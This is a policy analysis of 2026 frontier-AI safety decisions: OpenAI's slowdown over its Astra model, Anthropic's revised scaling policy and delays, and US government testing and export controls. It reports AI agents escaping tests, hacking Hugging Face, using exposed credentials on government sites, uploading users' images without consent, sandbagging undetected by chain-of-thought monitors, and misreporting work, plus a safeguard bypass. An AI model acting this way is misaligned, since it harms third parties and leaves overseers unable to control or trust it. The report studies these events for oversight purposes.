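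Astra often speculated in its reasoning that the institute's environment was simulated, and sometimes it was right. It may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real, in which case the result overstates the danger. Good behaviour in a test could be misleading for the same reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to state more clearly that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

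OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Its reasoning is shorter and less informative, and it has more control over what it writes. In one experiment, researchers told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Monitors that can also see a model's actions are much better at catching sabotage, because the actions are often incriminating. Deliberate underperformance leaves no such evidence, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect this behavior reliably.

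That is a problem for any framework based on capability thresholds, because a model that hid its abilities could be rated below a threshold it had actually crossed. Astra hid its abilities only when instructed to, and there is no sign in its record scores on cyber tests that it was holding back. But OpenAI's controls depend heavily on monitoring, and the first model to need them at the Critical level could sometimes evade monitoring.

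### What the framework required

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), barred further development of a model whose risk was still Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

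Both versions allow work to continue if the safeguards are good enough, so it matters who decides that and by what standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version generally did not say how confident the company had to be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". An earlier commentary, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, had proposed that any of the four groups involved should be able to veto a risky step or, in an emergency, halt work.

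OpenAI went further than its framework's wording by acting when it could not rule out a Critical rating, three and a half weeks before the rating was confirmed. It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped enough work. Fortune (2026) described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development of a Critical model while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI paused only the activities that lacked the new controls. This satisfies a rule that risks must be under control during development, but it is not a full halt.

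OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient. Outside testers contributed evidence, and the system card contains much that is unfavourable to the company, but OpenAI did not need outside approval for the release.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models it designates as Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that designation, so the requirement did not apply to the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 18 August, it also promised to revise the framework to take more account of where and how its models operate.

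### Was the pause too small or too late?

The pause was partial. OpenAI said it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". It stopped reinforcement learning completely for two weeks, but only on the latest models intended for release.

The charge that the slowdown came too late is stronger. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* pointed out that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's own investigation found that one of its teams had noticed in late May that models were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to models breaking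 into Hugging Face's systems. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could therefore have put some of the August protections in place before July.

OpenAI defended the slowdown as necessary to keep safeguards ahead of its models' abilities, and said the work had been very costly and had greatly delayed its research. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. OpenAI also had reason not to stop for long, because it expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to have Astra first.

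OpenAI's explanations for the delay are hard to reconcile. On 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune that the release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time on safety. The second account fits the dates better. The break-in seems to have caused the two-week training pause, and the Astra result led to stricter controls and probably lengthened the delay.

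Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It is a real precedent, but the threshold may not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and would have needed to rebuild its test environments anyway. The case does not show what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold and there were no other reasons to slow down.

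Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The Next Web doubted that a voluntary pause would survive commercial pressure and noted that Anthropic had withdrawn a similar promise in February.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, four weeks after restarting the large run. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. One agent had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere. Agents had also found and used access keys for Department of Education data. The government agencies and OpenAI said the agents had obtained no private government information.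 According to the Los Angeles Times, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

The problem went well beyond government websites. Financial Express reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* that OpenAI had contacted dozens of organisations. Agents had got round access controls, used exposed passwords and posted spam on public wikis. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an image-hosting site. These users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but they had not agreed to the uploads.

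Many of these actions required little skill. A model can use a password left in public view without Critical hacking ability, so a cyber threshold would not have prevented them. In late September, OpenAI was still learning what its models had done weeks or months earlier. The website incidents happened in the summer, so they do not show that the August controls had failed. OpenAI said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

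Three days later, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and, The Siasat Daily reported, more persistent. Persistence had contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, where models kept trying increasingly risky methods on problems they could not solve.

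Astra had been delayed because of a result about its capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of how it behaved. This difference affects which remedies can work. A developer can make a dangerous ability safer by limiting who may use it, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber features. Limiting access helps much less when the model exceeds its instructions, because it may do so even for a trusted user with an innocent request. If it also misreports its work, the user may not find out. Monitoring can catch some of this, but changing how the model behaves is more reliable, although it is hard to predict how long that will take.

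The decision did not affect products already on sale. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and on 29 September OpenAI updated its system card to describe "dots", new always-on agents powered by that model.

Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also warned that tests on single agents may not predict how groups of them behave, a fair concern given an incident in which agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford cautioned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions and noted that OpenAI had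 not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether a later model that passes has met the same standard.

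## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

OpenAI's framework let work on Astra continue as long as the company judged its own safeguards sufficient. Anthropic adopted a stricter rule in September 2023, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview.

### The promise of 2023

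The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. The policy defined ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. A model that became dangerous enough for the next level needed that level's safeguards.

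When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic becomes able to build a more capable model but not the safeguards for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The promise was a conditional form of prevention because it covered training as well as release, and a model that is never trained cannot be stolen or misused.

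Anthropic's promise to pause until safeguards were ready was weakest at ASL-4. The company had described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had not written those for ASL-4, which made the promise hard to apply or check at that level. It committed to write them before it reached ASL-3 and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems.

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Doubt therefore counted against the model. Anthropic also reported some small lapses in its first year under the policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities.

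### A precaution for Claude Opus 4

The new burden of proof mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. The worry was that the model might help people with modest skills and resources to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" in a statement that a commenter quoted under the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, according to the system card for the two models.

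The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that screened both requests and answers. Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that another model soon might. The safeguards were ready when the doubt about Opus 4 arose, so Anthropic could release the model.

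This was the policy at its best, because the company accepted an extra burden when it was only in doubt. But Anthropic later described that burden as reasonable, and the decision is little evidence of what it would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet just before applying it. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it amended a footnote that had excused it from defending the weights against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment extended the exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider a state had compromised.

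Anthropic had still not defined ASL-4, and the forum post accused it of abandoning its commitment to do so before reaching ASL-3. The commenter wondered whether the word "provisional" meant that Anthropic had technically kept its commitment, since it had never declared that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. If so, a company could run models under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution indefinitely without triggering the duties that came with reaching ASL-3.

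More testing did not settle how much biological risk Anthropic's models posed. By early 2026 the models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies end.

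### The revision of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The table compares the old wording, from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and the early statement on capability scaling, with the new wording, from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

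| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommended safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| When Anthropic would pause | Whenever "our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" | If it is clearly ahead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
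| When the pause would end | When the safeguards were ready | When the safeguards are ready or, if Anthropic was ahead, when "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

Anthropic kept a shorter list of things it would do whatever its rivals did, including maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. In April it added a sentence to the policy to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026, version history), though every company already has that freedom.

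Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act when a model approached a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US government had come to favour growth and competitiveness over safety rules. Third, some safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

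Anthropic noted that it could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company told Business Insider more bluntly that its decision to drop the promise reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

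Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always said that the policy would change, and it changed this part openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise as that moment seemed to be getting closer. Readers therefore have reason to discount other companies' if-then commitments too.

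### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a leading company can also improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that new recruits tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those firms then take an interest in it.

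The argument works only if the companies that continue are less careful than the one that stops. Some surely are, but the company that would take the lead matters most. If it is nearly as careful as the one that stops, handing it the lead does little harm. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of the first version. Six months after Anthropic revised its framework, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra.

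The case against pausing also depends on a pause reducing the careful company's influence. A long pause probably would, because a company needs strong models to study the dangers of strong models, and needs revenue to train them. A short pause might instead increase its influence. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview drew more attention from legislators and large companies than its warnings had. Amodei concedes that setting an example works to some extent even for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for the lead draws others into racing, and he thinks the standards it spreads are still far too low.

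In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on a company's choice of whether to stop alone. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when the company develops powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

That comparison leaves out the chance, *p*, that the pause persuades the others to slow down too. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the odds of a good outcome to 90%. The odds after a pause are then 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.8 only if *p* is above two-thirds. But if the odds under the rival are 75% instead of 60%, *p* only has to be above one-third. These figures are invented, which is much of the difficulty, because the answer depends heavily on how much more careful a company thinks it is than its rivals, and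 few companies are likely to judge that impartially.

Any developer, careful or reckless, can also make this argument. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, both can point to Chinese developers, and Chinese developers can point back. If they all reason this way, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies, which do not yet exist, to judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer.

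In version 3.0, Anthropic tries to limit the excuse with two promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it has matched them. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That is also the most likely situation. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

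OpenAI had already added an exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

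OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current rules because it takes effect only after a rival has done something specific. Anthropic needs no such event, since version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did and does not promise to delay in a close race. However, Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, while OpenAI's clause would in principle let its safeguards fall to just above those of the least careful developer. Each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

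### Risk reports in place of a pause

In place of the old promise, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

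The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development goes ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to press for regulation. These requirements make it harder to use this argument carelessly, but only people within Anthropic's own governance can enforce them.

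Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed too much from the public version for readers to judge its conclusions properly. No model met that description in February, though Anthropic was already trying out such reviews. Since April, the trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer.

The most informative review so far is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far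 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers learned from the review that the reassuring conclusion depended on the models' current limits, which a company's own report could not be trusted to reveal. Anthropic cannot keep relying on those limits while it works to remove them. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according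 to Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model also involves a doubling, but of overall AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate therefore does not show that Anthropic has reached that threshold, but it suggests that the compulsory reviews and promises to delay, which depend on the same definition, may soon matter.

### The delays of November 2026

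On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. He also described several other restrictions, and some reports confused these measures with one another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release, but the passage StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's essay applies the six weeks to pretraining. The pause on releases was a separate measure with no end date.

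| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | To improve alignment and protect the weights | From November to January at the earliest |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | No date given |
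| Use of each new frontier model to help develop its successors | To slow the loop in which AI improves AI | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

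Anthropic had also brought in outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its findings. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

The pretraining delay seems likely to slow AI only slightly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up as AI research accelerated, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks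 and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures come from a speculative model, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They also don't measure the main purpose of the six weeks, which was to make the next model harder to steal and better behaved, and which could make the delay worthwhile even if it didn't slow AI at all.

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could tell when the company had done enough. Anthropic also had not said that anyone would check the 14-day wait. It exempts safety research from the wait and defines for itself what counts as safety research. Evaluators with real access could address much of these concerns if Anthropic let them report on the dates and on how staff used each new model.

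There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in a filing to investors on 26 October, before Amodei presented the delay as an example to the industry. A false statement in that filing would have carried legal risk.

Anthropic held back more in 2026, after it withdrew the promise, than it is known to have done in the two and a half years the promise was in force. It withheld Mythos Preview, restricted its own staff and postponed a training run, though its policy required none of this.

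But Anthropic showed this restraint while it was doing well. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared and had released new versions of its main models ten days before that. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. This doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were short of money or a rival were pulling ahead, when a binding promise would matter most.

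A binding promise would also be useful to Anthropic's rivals. A company willing to slow down if Anthropic did needs to know how long Anthropic will wait and what would make it start again. For now, such a company knows only that Anthropic will resume pretraining when it is satisfied, in January or later.

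## The US government: early access and control of releases

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra was safe to release, and Anthropic will decide when to train its next model. Until the spring of 2026, the US government mostly left such decisions to the companies. Mythos Preview prompted the government to take a larger role. Within ten weeks of the model's announcement, the Trump administration had signed testing agreements with three more developers, ordered a voluntary review process for new models, and issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers.

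### CAISI and the May agreements

The US government tests unreleased models mainly through CAISI, a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

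On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their own agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

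The agreements give the government information but no power to act on it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that it found and none that CAISI found.

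CAISI also lost standing within the government in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the new agreements. In June they told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article described a struggle between security officials who wanted more say over testing and others who thought CAISI was already doing the job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

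In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under its science and cyber chiefs. By November CAISI still had no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics told the AP that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check for interference if CAISI publishes nothing.

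### The order of 2 June

In early May the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. The measure Trump signed a month later was voluntary. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

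1. National security agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
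4. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through the head of NIST, and only as one of the parties the lead agencies consult.

A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, while some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If 7 April counts as the date Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, a 30-day period would have begun on 8 March, less than two weeks after Anthropic's staff started using an early version. A 90-day period would have begun on 7 January, about seven weeks before staff started using it, so Anthropic would have had to delay the programme or hand over a model that was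 not ready for its own employees.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model. The public may receive it much later, so the government could have a longer head start over ordinary users than over the partners. The access step does not fit a model built purely for internal use, because there is no release date to count back from.

The order also defines covered models only by their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks.

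The order also dealt with defence. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, were to form a clearinghouse with industry to check newly found flaws and decide which to patch first. This could relieve maintainers who receive too many reports. CISA was also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had trouble reaching organisations like these. The order provided no new money and only called for a check on whether existing grants could help.

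Trump's executive order specified that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. The firm also expected parts of the voluntary scheme to be included in government contracts, where companies that want the business would have to comply.

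The order's denial of licensing power covered only powers that the section itself might create. A separate clause preserved departments' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power to license exports. The order also gave developers no rights that they could enforce against the government.

### The framework that companies could read but not copy

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other chosen companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that people at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that had seen it relied largely on memory.

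The public's information comes mainly from people who attended. Axios's earlier *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

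During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log who used it. These precautions are sensible because the government's copy of an unreleased model is one more copy that a spy could steal. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result, since later training can change the model's abilities. But the government may then learn of a dangerous ability months after the developer's staff began using the model. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before such a review would normally begin. The framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

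The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them. It does not cover Chinese developers either. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies that want to stay in the US government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American systems in some areas.

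More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) explained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the briefings, leaving them to guess at rules the biggest companies knew. The secrecy could also weaken the scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer without knowing what they were agreeing to.

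There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn from the questions where defences are weak. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, which is also secret. The order requires only the testing process to be classified, and the government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have and how a developer can dispute the result, while keeping the questions secret.

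OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

### Fable 5 and the export-control directive

The government had already intervened twice without the framework by the time officials showed it to companies. It first intervened on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

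The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, without setting a rule for the whole industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. The firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. In the letter, the department cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

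Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the directive did not order it to cut off Americans. It did so because the directive took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

According to Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

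Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass had only let through requests in the "safety margin", Anthropic's name for the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and had not given anyone access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

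Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But it named the models it tested, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison on most of them. If the conclusion is right, the government removed a model from the market because of something users could still do with models it did not remove.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only public source for this, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month.

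On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

The directive was poorly matched to the reported problem in two ways. It applied only to foreigners, although a criminal in the United States could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. It also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had, although the report was about Fable 5's safeguards. As a result, defenders lost their best tool for two weeks or more while the maintainers of much open-source software still had flaws to repair. Both problems probably arose because officials used their existing power over exports rather than one designed for unsafe models.

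Officials still had some reason to act first. Three days after the release, they could not easily have known whether the bypass was minor or the start of something worse. If the danger had been real, waiting two weeks for a careful comparison would have been the more serious mistake. That justifies a short suspension while experts check the facts. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify once other models had turned out to do the same things, unless the comparison took most of that time.

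Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass has to be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much does it add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
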